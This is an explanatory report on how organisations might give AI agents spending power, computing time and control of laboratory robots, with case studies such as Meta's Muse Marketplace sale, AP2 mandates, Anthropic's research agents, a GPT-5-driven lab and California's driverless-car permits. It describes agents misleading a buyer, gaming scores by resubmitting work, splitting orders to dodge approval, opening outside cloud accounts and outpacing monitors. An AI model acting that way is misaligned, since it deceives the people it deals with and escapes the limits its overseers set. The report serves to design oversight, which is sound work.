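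Kaziukėnas thought the Shopify route probably uses the Universal Commerce Protocol. AP2 is designed to work with that protocol, but this doesn't show that Muse uses AP2's mandates. When Muse fills in a web form, the shop receives the same card details a person would have typed, with no proof of what the user asked for.

Shops can also refuse to deal with agents. IBTimes Australia's *10 Things You Must Know About Meta Muse, the AI Agent* reports that Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site, citing security and user experience. According to The Week, Meta eventually plans to take a small fee on purchases made through Muse, so it would earn more if the agent bought more. Meta's interests may therefore differ from its users', which is a good reason for users to set spending limits with a bank or card provider as well as in the app.

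### Why a small budget needs little evidence

A spending cap fixes the largest direct loss before the agent starts. If the research agent has a prepaid card with $2,000 on it, the company can lose at most $2,000 from the card, whether the agent makes mistakes or follows a criminal's instructions. Nobody can predict the largest loss from giving an agent access to the company's files. A leaked recipe, for example, might cost the company nothing or ruin a product line.

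This makes it possible to work out how much testing a budget deserves. Let *B* be the budget, *S* the value of the time saved by letting the agent buy without approval, and *p* the share of spending that the agent wastes. The grant is worth making if *pB* is less than *S*, which means that *p* must be below *S*/*B*. By the rule of three, *n* clean test orders support an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. Assuming that a failed order wastes its full price and that orders are of similar size, the chemist therefore needs

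*n* ≥ 3*B*/*S*.

If the clerk's time costs $45 an hour and he spends ten minutes on each of 20 orders, approving them all costs $150. With a budget of $2,000, the agent would need 40 clean test orders. If the 20 orders were larger and the budget were $200,000, skipping approval would still save $150, but the agent would need 4,000 clean test orders.

The calculation doesn't account for deliberate misuse, and it assumes that the test orders resemble the real ones. A forged web page that misled the agent on every order could make all 20 fail. The cap would still limit the loss to $2,000, so it is useful even when nobody trusts the estimated failure rate.

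The spending cap has to be outside the agent's control. For example, the bank can decline any payment that would take the total over $2,000. If the agent is only instructed to stay within that limit, it may misread or ignore the instruction.

### Losses that a spending cap misses

A spending cap limits only the money that leaves an account. An agent can cost its user far more than the cap by making promises, giving things away or buying something that looks harmless but does damage.

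| Route around the cap | Example | A better limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | The agent starts a free software trial that becomes a two-year subscription at $200 a month. It has spent nothing, but the company may owe $4,800 | No authority to accept terms beyond a single purchase |
| Debt | A supplier ships $9,000 of goods and sends an invoice | No credit accounts, and notice to suppliers that the agent can pay only by card |
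| Sales and gifts | The agent sells a spare $3,000 instrument for $300 | A minimum price, and a person's approval for each sale |
| Split payments | Orders above $200 need approval, so the agent buys a $900 pump as five parts at $180 each | A limit on the total, with related orders reviewed together |
| Helper agents | Five helpers each receive a $2,000 limit, which allows $10,000 in all | One budget that they share |
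| Dangerous goods | A $40 solvent starts a fire | A list of permitted products |

AP2 can handle some of these. It has separate settings for the size of each payment and the total budget. If the chemist allowed 20 payments of up to $200 each but forgot to set a budget, the agent could spend $4,000. If the budget were $2,000, whoever checks the payments would have to keep a running total and, once the agent had spent $1,930, reject any payment over $70.

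The running total applies to one mandate, so two mandates with $2,000 budgets would let the agent spend $4,000. To prevent double spending, AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. A misbehaving agent might break this rule, so the chemist is better protected by signing only one mandate and keeping only $2,000 in the account behind it.

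She can also list the exact products and quantities the agent may buy. A basket with extra or missing items then fails the check. Version 0.2 requires the agent to buy everything on such a list in one checkout, because splitting the list across several checkouts could cause duplicate orders. This suits one delivery of gloves but would be awkward for 20 small orders over ten days, because each would need its own list.

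None of these settings takes a supplier's terms and conditions into account. The $4,800 subscription would pass every check on the day the agent signed up, because it cost nothing that day. Later payments might fail, but the company could still owe the money.

### The Muse keyboard sale

In September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's AI, Muse, handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, which describes the screenshots he posted, gives the asking price as 15 Canadian dollars. Lautier reports in *L'IA Muse de Meta envoie un parfait inconnu chez cet utilisateur* that Muse agreed to sell the keyboard for ten. A later Mint article put the offer at $600, but that conflicts with these accounts and is almost certainly wrong.

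Muse gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged an evening pickup. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and found nobody there. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was away and knew nothing about the visit. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologised to the buyer from Robb's account before telling Robb what had happened.

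Robb first said he had never approved the arrangement, but when he went through the records with Meta, he found that he had approved more than he realised. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* reports that Muse had asked him whether it could send Marketplace messages just once or permanently, and he chose "Allow Always". The permission covered a reply template containing the pickup address, which he had given Muse himself.

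According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Robb had expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or invited a buyer to his building. Meta's review found "no breach of privacy controls". Both accounts can be true, because the software followed the permission as Meta had defined it and Robb had understood it to allow less. Robb says Meta intends to make the prompt clearer.

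A spending cap would not have helped, because Robb was selling a keyboard and spent nothing. His direct loss would have been five dollars off the price, but the loss of privacy had no obvious limit. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* reports that Muse asks for approval before it completes a purchase or sends an email but can carry out "low-risk" tasks without asking. The purchase controls didn't apply to Robb's sale, because it required only messages, which he had already allowed permanently.

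Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* distinguishes letting an agent conduct a conversation from approving every decision it makes there. Permissions based on an action's consequences would fit this distinction better than permissions based on the tool the agent uses. Muse could freely answer questions about the keyboard for sale, but ask the user before accepting a price, disclosing an address or agreeing a time. That would mean perhaps two prompts per sale, few enough to avoid approval fatigue.

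If a user signs an open AP2 mandate as casually as Robb chose "Allow Always", the bank will have strong proof that the user approved something they didn't mean to approve. A trusted screen should therefore state the worst case in plain words, such as "this agent can spend up to $2,000 at these four shops by Friday".

### Who pays for an agent's mistake

The company is usually bound by a purchase its agent makes, even if nobody at the company read the order. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form a contract without a person reviewing the terms. Its drafters had simpler programs in mind when they finished it in 1999, but the principle covers an agent that places an ordinary order. If the research agent buys the wrong gloves, the company will probably have to rely on the supplier's returns policy.

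US card payment rules limit what a cardholder owes when somebody uses the card without authority. A cardholder who gave an agent the card and told it to shop will struggle to claim that protection when the agent chooses badly, because the agent had authority to buy. It is less clear what should happen when a stranger's hidden instructions take over the agent. The cardholder did not want the purchase, but the payment may have come from an agent she authorised and stayed within every limit she set.

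AP2 supplies evidence for such disputes but does not decide them. Suppose the chemist's mandate allowed $200 per order and a supplier charged $900. The signed records would show that someone accepted a payment that should have failed, which helps the company's case against the supplier or the payment firms. If the agent instead bought $190 of useless glassware from an approved supplier, the same records would show that everyone else did their job, which leaves the company with the loss. In its documentation, Google says it expects the payment networks to use AP2's records to help set rules for whether the user, the agent's developer, the merchant or a payment firm is responsible for a bad transaction.

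The company might try to recover the money from the agent's developer, but success would depend on its contract and on proving that the product was faulty.

Insurance could cover part of the remaining risk, though many policies don't make clear whether they cover losses caused by AI. If an insurer asks how the company controls the agent's purchases, the most useful documents would be the card's limits, the list of approved suppliers and a record of declined test payments, because they show how losses are capped. A policy for a $2,000 budget would hardly be worth the paperwork. The company should instead ask its insurer whether its existing policy covers a fire caused by something the agent bought, since a fire could cost many times the budget.

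### The $2,000 request

The chemist should approve the money in two parts. Suppose 14 of the 20 planned orders are for gloves and glassware, worth about $1,400, and the other six are for solvents and resins, worth about $600. The agent can place the 14 ordinary orders itself. The clerk places the six chemical orders after checking each product against the agent's proposal, which takes him about an hour.

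For ordinary orders, the company issues a prepaid card with an initial balance of $500. The card works only with the supplier's restricted catalogue, allows payments of up to $200 and expires after ten working days. The clerk adds the rest of the budget after checking the first five orders against what the agent was supposed to buy, so an early fault can waste at most $500. The 300 clean test orders are more than enough evidence for this budget, since only 40 were needed according to the calculation above.

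The agent gets no credit account and no authority to sell anything or accept a subscription. The company also tells the supplier in writing that the agent can buy only by card and that a person must confirm any other commitment.

Before the first order, engineers test the card by trying to pay $201, pay a different supplier, spend more than the card holds and use it after its expiry date. The card provider should decline every attempt. They then ask the supplier's system to send an invoice instead of charging the card, because invoicing is the most likely way for an agent with a $2,000 budget to run up a $9,000 bill.

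## How computing power is allocated to agents

Suppose a company's research agent requests 500 GPU-hours to simulate how a cracked coating behaves in the cold. At $3 per GPU-hour, renting the processors would cost $1,500, and a spending cap can limit that loss as it does for other purchases. But the company's chief chemist also has to consider what else the agent could run on the processors, because more computing power can make the agent more capable.

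### What an agent can do with more computing power

An agent with more computing power can keep trying for longer. If it solves a problem in one attempt out of three, three independent attempts give it about a 70% chance of success. Repetition also makes rare misconduct more likely. An agent that oversteps its permissions once in 1,000 runs has a 39% chance of doing so at least once in 500 runs.

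An agent can work faster by running many jobs, or many copies of itself, at the same time. An allocation of 500 GPU-hours would last about three weeks on one GPU, but an agent running on 500 GPUs could use it up in an hour, before anyone had read a log.

Finally, an agent can train other models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents retrain small language models. Each run took about 30 minutes on one H200, a powerful GPU, so 500 GPU-hours on the same chip would cover about 1,000 runs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that, given enough computing power, current trends point towards AI systems that develop their own successors. The chemist's request is far too small for that, but large enough that the grant should specify what the processors are for.

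### Quotas, queues and approvals

A quota limits what an account may use. It needs to limit both total use and the number of GPUs in use at once. An agent limited to eight GPUs at a time, with no limit on the total, could use 2,688 GPU-hours in two weeks. If the only limit were a total of 500 GPU-hours, the agent could use them all in an hour by running 500 GPUs at once.

On shared computers, a program called a scheduler manages a queue of jobs. The user states how many processors a job needs and for how long. The scheduler starts the job when enough processors are free and stops it when its time runs out. This works well for agents because the scheduler enforces the limit whatever the agent intends.

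Organisations can also set a compute budget for each task and require a person to approve large runs. The scheduler should add up related jobs before applying the approval threshold. Otherwise, an agent could stay below a limit of 100 GPU-hours by splitting a 500 GPU-hour run into six jobs.

A fixed quota of computing power also allows more agent work over time. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work, so a quota that allowed ten helper agents at the start of the year might allow 18 by the end.

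### What the ACCESS programme asks of researchers

Scientists have long had to justify their use of shared computers. ACCESS, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation, gives researchers time on supercomputers and requires more evidence for larger amounts. The table combines the credit limits in ACCESS's *Use credits* with the requirements that Texas A&M High Performance Research Computing listed in spring 2025.

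| Tier | Maximum credits | Written evidence | When researchers can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | An overview of the work | Any time |
| Discover | 1,500,000 | One page | Any time |
| Accelerate | 3,000,000 | Up to three pages | Any time |
| Maximize | None; awards are in units of particular machines | Up to ten pages | Every six months |

One credit is worth about an hour on one processor core or a gigabyte of storage, according to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*, and a GPU-hour takes more credits. Researchers receive half their credits at the start and half later. They can begin with a small project and upgrade once they understand their needs, according to ACCESS's *Prepare Requests*. Even an Explore request requires the lead researcher's CV, and the University of Michigan's *Getting Started with the NSF ACCESS Program* tells applicants to estimate their planned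 usage.

A good estimate of computing needs can be very short. *ACCESS allocation management*, a guide from the Zwicky Transient Facility telescope survey, reproduces the survey's justification for 5,000 GPU-hours. The astronomers had about 56 million records of changing starlight to process at roughly a quarter of a second each, or about 3,900 hours in total, and they explained that some records needed extra memory. A reviewer can check the multiplication and ask whether a margin of about 1,100 hours is reasonable.

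An agent's request for computing power should have the same form as a scientist's, but a reviewer could learn very little from its length. Writing ten pages takes a scientist days, which discourages frivolous requests, while an agent can write them in minutes. A small trial that measures how long one simulation takes would be better evidence. The CV should be that of the person responsible for the agent, and the agent's own record should name the model version that did the work.

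Releasing half the allocation first and allowing unused hours to be returned would both work for agents, but a six-month wait for review would not. According to the telescope survey's guide, unused hours can always be returned. Review also doesn't have to lead to heavy cuts. In the round for its largest awards that closed in September 2024, ACCESS (2024) awarded more than 4 million GPU-hours to 90 projects, and the average project received 90% of what it had requested.

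ACCESS is a less useful model for preventing waste. Jetstream, a research cloud where people can use ACCESS credits, warns teachers that students will leave virtual machines running and use up credits faster than expected. It recommends greatly overestimating how long the machines will run. For an agent, shutting down idle machines automatically would be better, since a larger allowance would also give the agent more credits to misuse.

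### How Anthropic supplies its research agents

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The company's index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. At AL3 the AI collaborates under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

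Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it. Anthropic had its own models grade Claude's role from internal records such as Slack messages, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the models graded their own contribution fairly.

The index also does not specify how much computing power Claude may use without asking. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) had proposed other measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. That share could rise as agents take over work, even if a company does not change how it grades their autonomy.

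About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If each cost $4 an hour to run, as Chen and colleagues report for their research agents, together they would cost about $2.9 million a day. The true cost may be very different, but with this many agents, a small change in each one's allowance would change the total by a large amount.

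Chen and colleagues, who worked with Anthropic, gave their agents computing power only after a monitor had approved their code. Five agents at a time tried to reduce one fault in a small model, such as deception. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing its method and submitted the code. The monitor, also running on Claude, checked that the code followed the rules and matched the paper. An approved agent could use the GPU for its half hour of training, but any edit to the code cancelled the approval. The agents stopped after 48 hours, or sooner if they were no longer improving.

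The agents produced roughly 150 scored methods for each fault. Each method took half an hour to train, so training used about 75 GPU-hours per fault, not counting the computing power used for scoring and for running the agents. The agents' best methods beat the best human proposal for all seven faults on which people had submitted ideas. However, the people had up to eight hours each and could not test or revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues point out that taking the highest of 150 noisy scores makes the best method look better than it is.

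Some agents exploited the noise in their scores. The researchers found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs from the results. One common method was to resubmit unchanged work in the hope of getting a better score by chance. More computing power would have given these agents more chances to get lucky, so a company should count failed attempts as well as successful ones when it judges an agent's results.

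Anthropic gave each agent a larger budget in an earlier experiment, in April. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power, or roughly $22 per agent-hour. They recovered 97% of a gap in model performance, compared with 23% for two people in a week. A computer could score the results in both experiments, which made it practical to give agents many small allotments without a person judging each result.

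Companies also choose which research gets computing power. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing for safety work. Within AI-led research, the share was about 12%. When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times. IFP, a US think tank, proposes moving resources from automated AI research that crosses set risk thresholds to safety research or new uses of AI.

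### What a larger budget buys

An agent's test score depends partly on how much computing power the testers allow. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 unsolved mathematics problems associated with Paul Erdős. Each model had one attempt per problem, which ended once it had cost $300 or taken 72 hours of working time. A program checked every proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other models solved none.

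The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts it solved five problems.

| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | None solved |

Under a $100 cap, Astra would have solved only problem 74, and only in two of its six attempts. Spending beyond $300 brought smaller gains. The first two solutions came from a benchmark run that Adamczewski and Bloom estimate cost roughly $20,000, while reaching all five cost more than $220,000. The later attempts varied in budget and set-up, so they can't show exactly how success rises with spending. But 172 failed attempts on the other problems suggest that a company can spend a lot on repeated attempts without solving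 a problem.

These results don't show the limit of what AI can do. Epoch AI's results page for *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. On 1 September, Epoch AI had complained in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that AI companies disclosed little about the experiments behind their best mathematical results. Without the number of attempts and their cost, nobody can tell how much it would cost to repeat such a result.

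The $300 cap also failed at first because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, and the testing software used those of an older model, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to reach the $300 limit had spent $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the scores and did not count a solution that had cost $405. A company can avoid this problem by limiting GPU-hours as well as dollars and by comparing its own meter with the provider's bill.

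Testers should repeat safety tests when an agent's budget rises substantially. An agent that can't break into a system on a $300 budget might succeed with $3,000.

### Identity checks at cloud providers

An agent that runs out of computing power inside the company might try to rent more outside it. Cloud providers usually ask a new customer for an email address, a phone number and a payment card. Many also limit access to powerful GPUs until the customer requests a higher quota. These checks help the provider collect payment and keep out obvious fraudsters, but the provider learns little from them about what the customer will run.

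ACCESS is stricter about who can apply. It requires lead researchers to belong to a US institution and every user to have an email address that matches their institution, so a Gmail address is not acceptable (ACCESS, 2025).

The US government has tried to make cloud providers check foreign customers. A 2021 executive order required the Commerce Department to write rules for these checks, and the department proposed them in January 2024. Providers would have to collect and verify details such as a foreign customer's name, address and means of payment. They would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement drew on a 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, while the rules were still a proposal. The 2021 order remained in place, but it does not itself require providers to check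 customers.

Checking a customer's identity doesn't show whether a person or an agent is opening the account. Suppose the research agent has a company mailbox and an unrestricted company card with $2,000 on it. It could receive the confirmation code, accept the terms and rent about 667 GPU-hours at $3 each, more than it asked the chemist for. The provider would have correctly identified the company as its customer, but the company might not know the account existed, and its quotas and monitoring wouldn't cover it. Because cloud providers often bill after use, the company could owe more than the card held.

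The account might also outlast the task. In the UK AI Security Institute's live-internet incident, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The company should therefore have an administrator open every cloud account and give the agent a credential that works only inside it. The agent already can't use the purchasing card from the previous request to open an account, since the card works only in one supplier's catalogue. Providers could also ask whether an agent will operate an account and require a named person to approve any increase in its quota.

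### The computing cost of oversight

Monitoring an agent also takes computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for inference, or running a model. The share varies widely between jobs. At 20%, if a training run spent 1,000 GPU-hours on inference and another 1,000 on updating the model, monitoring would add about 200 hours, or 10% of the total. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the figure reflected internal research.

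OpenAI checks agents in stages to keep costs down. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to more expensive AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

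An agent might therefore keep running for an hour after the system first detects a problem. With eight GPUs it could use eight GPU-hours, but with 500 it could use the chemist's whole budget. Limiting how many GPUs an agent can use at once gives monitors time to respond.

Human attention remains scarce even where software checks every action. Anthropic's monitor screens each agent action before it happens, and in August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Mint reports that a second system flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and that about 50 reach a person. These figures don't measure how much misconduct the systems miss.

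Investigating a failure can cost far more than monitoring a small agent. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million of computing power to investigate the Hugging Face attack. A company that gives agents large allocations should reserve some capacity for investigating failures.

### The 500 GPU-hours

The chemist should approve the request in two stages and only for simulations. The agent first explains its estimate as the astronomers did: 400 simulations at about an hour each, plus a quarter more for failed runs.

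The agent then receives 50 GPU-hours to show that the simulations work. Before it can access the database, engineers hide the results of 40 past tests, 20 in which the coating cracked and 20 in which it didn't. The agent predicts each result. If it were guessing, it would get 28 or more right less than 1% of the time, but the chemist wants predictions accurate enough to use, so she sets the pass mark in advance at 32. If the agent falls short, the company has spent $150 and keeps the other $1,350.

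If it passes, the scheduler releases the remaining 450 hours, with at most eight processors in use at once. The machines run only the approved simulation software and have no internet connection. The agent can't use them to train models or start helpers, and unused hours return to the company when the ten-day grant ends. Engineers check these limits by submitting a job for nine processors and another that tries to load a language model, both of which should fail.

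Monitoring the agent would cost little. If the agent used $4 of model time an hour for the two and a half days that the simulations take, the bill would be about $250, and monitoring would add $50, based on OpenAI's estimate of 20%. The simulations don't need this kind of monitoring, because they are ordinary programs.

The chemist needs to guard against lucky results. If each of the other 360 simulations had a 1% chance of seeming to explain the crack by accident, she should expect three or four false explanations. Before running each batch, the agent should record what the batch is meant to test, and afterwards it should report every result, including the failures. She can then choose the most promising explanations to test on real samples.

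## How agents are given control of laboratories, robots and vehicles

The simulations can suggest why the coating cracks, but the chief chemist needs real samples to check the simulations. The research agent has asked for two days on a laboratory robot to make and test the samples. Its other requests put the company's money and secrets at risk, while a mistake with the robot could injure someone directly.

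Physical harm can happen faster than people can respond. A robot arm moving at one metre a second travels about 25 centimetres in the quarter of a second that an alert person needs to react. A monitoring system that sends an alert within 30 minutes can't prevent a collision. Physical harm is also harder to reverse than digital harm. Engineers can restore a deleted file from a backup, but they can't separate two liquids that have reacted.

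Engineers can build limits into machines. If a heater has a separate switch that cuts its power at 80°C, it won't reach 200°C, whatever the agent requests. Like a spending cap, such a limit reduces how much evidence a chemist needs about the agent itself.

### From a proposed experiment to a running robot

Suppose the agent wants to mix an epoxy resin with a new hardener, spread the mixture on a steel panel, cure it at 60°C and then cool it until it cracks. The company can put five safeguards between this plan and an accident:

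1. **Protocol check.** Ordinary software compares the plan with what the robot can do. It rejects a volume that won't fit in the container, or a step that uses a missing instrument. Engineers can also try a new procedure with water first.
2. **Screening of materials.** The company checks each ingredient, the combination and the amount. Epoxy gives off heat as it hardens. A spoonful gets warm, but a large batch can get hot enough to smoke or catch fire. A list of permitted chemicals would miss this danger, so the company also needs a maximum batch size.
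3. **Human approval.** The chemist approves each batch of experiments and concentrates on anything new, such as an unfamiliar hardener. She doesn't approve every movement of the arm.
4. **Hardware limits.** The robot works inside an enclosure, and opening the door stops the arm. Separate devices limit its force and the heater's temperature, and the agent has no access to their settings.
5. **Emergency stop.** A technician can press a button that halts the machine. Its wiring bypasses the agent's software, so it works even if that software has crashed.

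Stopping isn't always safe. If the robot halts halfway through a batch, the resin keeps hardening and heating up. Engineers therefore have to define a safe stop for each machine in advance. For this robot, the arm should stay still and the heater should turn off, but the ventilation should keep running.

### GPT-5 in a robotic laboratory

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published the results of six months of experiments that GPT-5 had designed. The experiments ran in Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston, an automated facility that people control remotely through software. They aimed to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents and chemicals instead of in living cells.

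In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a lab in which GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts for each reaction on a plastic plate with 384 small wells. A checking program rejected any design with an unavailable ingredient, a forbidden volume or a faulty layout. Other software turned the accepted designs into jobs for robots, which mixed the reactions, incubated them and measured the protein. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round.

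The laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates, 480 of them in the six main rounds. The best mixture made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best earlier recipe, which cost $698 a gram.

GPT-5 did not produce all of this saving. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the earlier recipe's cost, and Ginkgo's standard procedure already used less of both per reaction. Before the fourth round, people also improved the extract and the DNA, gave GPT-5 internet access and data analysis tools, and showed it the paper describing the earlier recipe. Costs then fell sharply, but the study can't separate the effects of these changes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) also acknowledges that the result covers only one protein and one production system.

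People kept control of most of the physical work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' instructions, prepared the chemicals, and loaded and unloaded the machines. When GPT-5 wrote notes criticising the variation between identical reactions, staff changed some of the stock solutions so the robots could dispense them more accurately.

GPT-5 also couldn't order anything. It could use only the chemicals on a fixed list, although it often suggested others in its notes. The researchers asked it to rank its suggestions, then bought those that were commercially available and added them to the list. Most of the enzymes it suggested were not for sale. GPT-5 later got internet access, which let it read more but not buy chemicals or rewrite the robots' instructions.

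Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one, GPT-5 tried to change the required amount of a basic ingredient to make room for others, and the wells received more liquid than allowed. The researchers then changed the checking program to prevent this. In the other, a mistake in converting units left every well with only two sugars, so no protein formed.

Both plates passed the check, so a design can satisfy the software and still be wrong. The rate of two in 480 covers only the designs that the laboratory ran. GPT-5's error rate was probably higher, because the researchers had it produce twice as many designs as they needed, expecting some to fail the check. The errors wasted a few chemicals, but an overfilled container could be much more serious in a laboratory that works with hot solvents.

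### An agent that writes the robot's instructions

*A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) describes ProtoPilot, a system with broader permissions. A person sets the goal of the experiment, and ProtoPilot writes the procedure, turns it into code for the robots, checks the code and runs it. In one DNA assembly study, it used the results to revise its own procedure.

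This is useful because laboratory procedures rarely work the first time, but it also makes the protocol check harder. Ginkgo's software had to check the ingredients and volumes for a procedure that people had already written, while a check on ProtoPilot's code must also cover the order and timing of the steps and the instruments' movements. A company that gives an agent this much freedom should rely more on hardware limits, which work even if the check misses a dangerous instruction.

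An agent's permission to run experiments should be separate from permission to declare them successful. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) discusses A-Lab, which used robots and machine learning to make inorganic materials. In January 2026, the A-Lab team corrected its published claims about how new some of the materials were and whether the syntheses had worked. Similarly, if a research agent tells a chemist why her panels cracked, she should have someone examine them before she accepts the explanation.

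### Screening customers and materials

A remote laboratory may never meet its customers, so it has to check who they are and what they want to do. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA have some of the most developed checks. In voluntary guidance published in 2010, the US government asked these companies to verify their customers and compare each ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If a sequence raises concern, the company asks the customer how they intend to use it before deciding whether to sell it.

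Remote laboratories can use similar checks, but they must also review the procedure, because the danger can come from what the robot does with a material. They have mostly had to write their own rules for this.

Many of these checks assume that the customer is a person. A university email address may show where a scientist works, but not whether she or her agent wrote the request. Asking about the purpose of an experiment is less useful when an agent can write a convincing answer in seconds. If a trustworthy scientist's agent has been hijacked by hidden instructions on a web page, the laboratory could verify the scientist correctly and still accept a request she never made.

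A laboratory can reduce these risks by requiring customers to disclose when an agent is sending requests and to name a person responsible for it. If a request raises concern, staff should call that person on a number they already have instead of replying to the agent. They should also review an account's requests together, since a series of experiments may be worrying even if each one looks routine.

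The Ginkgo project avoided much of this problem because people chose the DNA. Every reaction in a round used the same DNA template, so GPT-5 could not make the laboratory produce a different protein. An agent that assembles DNA needs closer control, and its laboratory should screen the finished sequence as well as the pieces it buys. OpenAI says its results may have implications for biosecurity, which it assesses under its Preparedness Framework.

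### California's permits for driverless cars

Driverless cars are the most developed public example of staged access for machines that can kill, apart from weapons, which raise separate legal questions. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may use them on public roads. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the current rules on 28 April. A company must test the cars with a test driver inside, then without one, before it can apply to offer them for public use.

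The table shows the main requirements for light vehicles, which weigh up to 10,000 pounds. The testing requirements come from the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7*, and the deployment requirements from its *Order to Adopt Article 3.8*.

| Permit | Road miles needed first | Other main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | None | Tests under controlled conditions; trained drivers; a description of the safety case; $5 million to cover damages |
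| Testing without a driver | 50,000 with a test driver | Records of system failures, collisions and hard braking; a constant communication link; a plan for emergency services |
| Public deployment without a driver | 50,000 more without a driver | An updated record of road performance, including cars that got stuck in traffic; cars that cannot drive themselves outside their approved conditions |

Low-speed vehicles need 10,000 test miles at each stage, and heavy trucks need 500,000. The miles must cover the vehicle's operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and times of day the company designed it for. A company that has tested only on dry streets can't use those miles to get a permit for snow.

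A company's cars could drive 100,000 miles without an injury and still have a true injury rate almost 40 times that of human drivers. Besides mileage, the DMV examines the company's safety case and can consult outside experts. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the DMV must find that a car poses no "unreasonable risk" before approving deployment, but that the rules don't define the term.

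The California DMV used to require companies to report every time a test car left autonomous mode. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it dropped this requirement because the reports included routine and precautionary interventions and gave little useful safety information. Companies now report failures that prevent the system from driving reliably. The old rule could also have encouraged companies to tell their drivers to intervene less. The chemist would create the same problem if she counted every precautionary press of the emergency stop against the research agent.

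A company that tests vehicles without drivers needs new approval to make certain changes, such as adding a new area or raising the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. For a light vehicle, approval usually requires another 25,000 miles of testing with a driver. Seven kinds of change need approval, but new software is not one of them, so the rule is less strict than a grant that names an agent's model version.

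The California DMV can suspend or revoke a permit, normally after 15 days' notice, but it must act at once if it finds an imminent hazard. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the testing rules, defines an imminent hazard as a condition likely to cause severe injury before an investigation could finish. The DMV can also impose smaller restrictions, such as reducing the number of cars or requiring a driver in certain conditions. A company can lose its testing permit solely for failing to answer a request for information.

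Other authorities have narrower powers. The California Public Utilities Commission has separate rules for robotaxi services. Police officers can report a car's traffic violations but can't suspend its permit. During an emergency, local officials can order cars out of an area, and the company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes. According to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*, the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026.

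### The Cruise suspension

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day and showed them video of the crash. The DMV later said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. It learned from another government agency that the car had moved again, and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video at the meeting.

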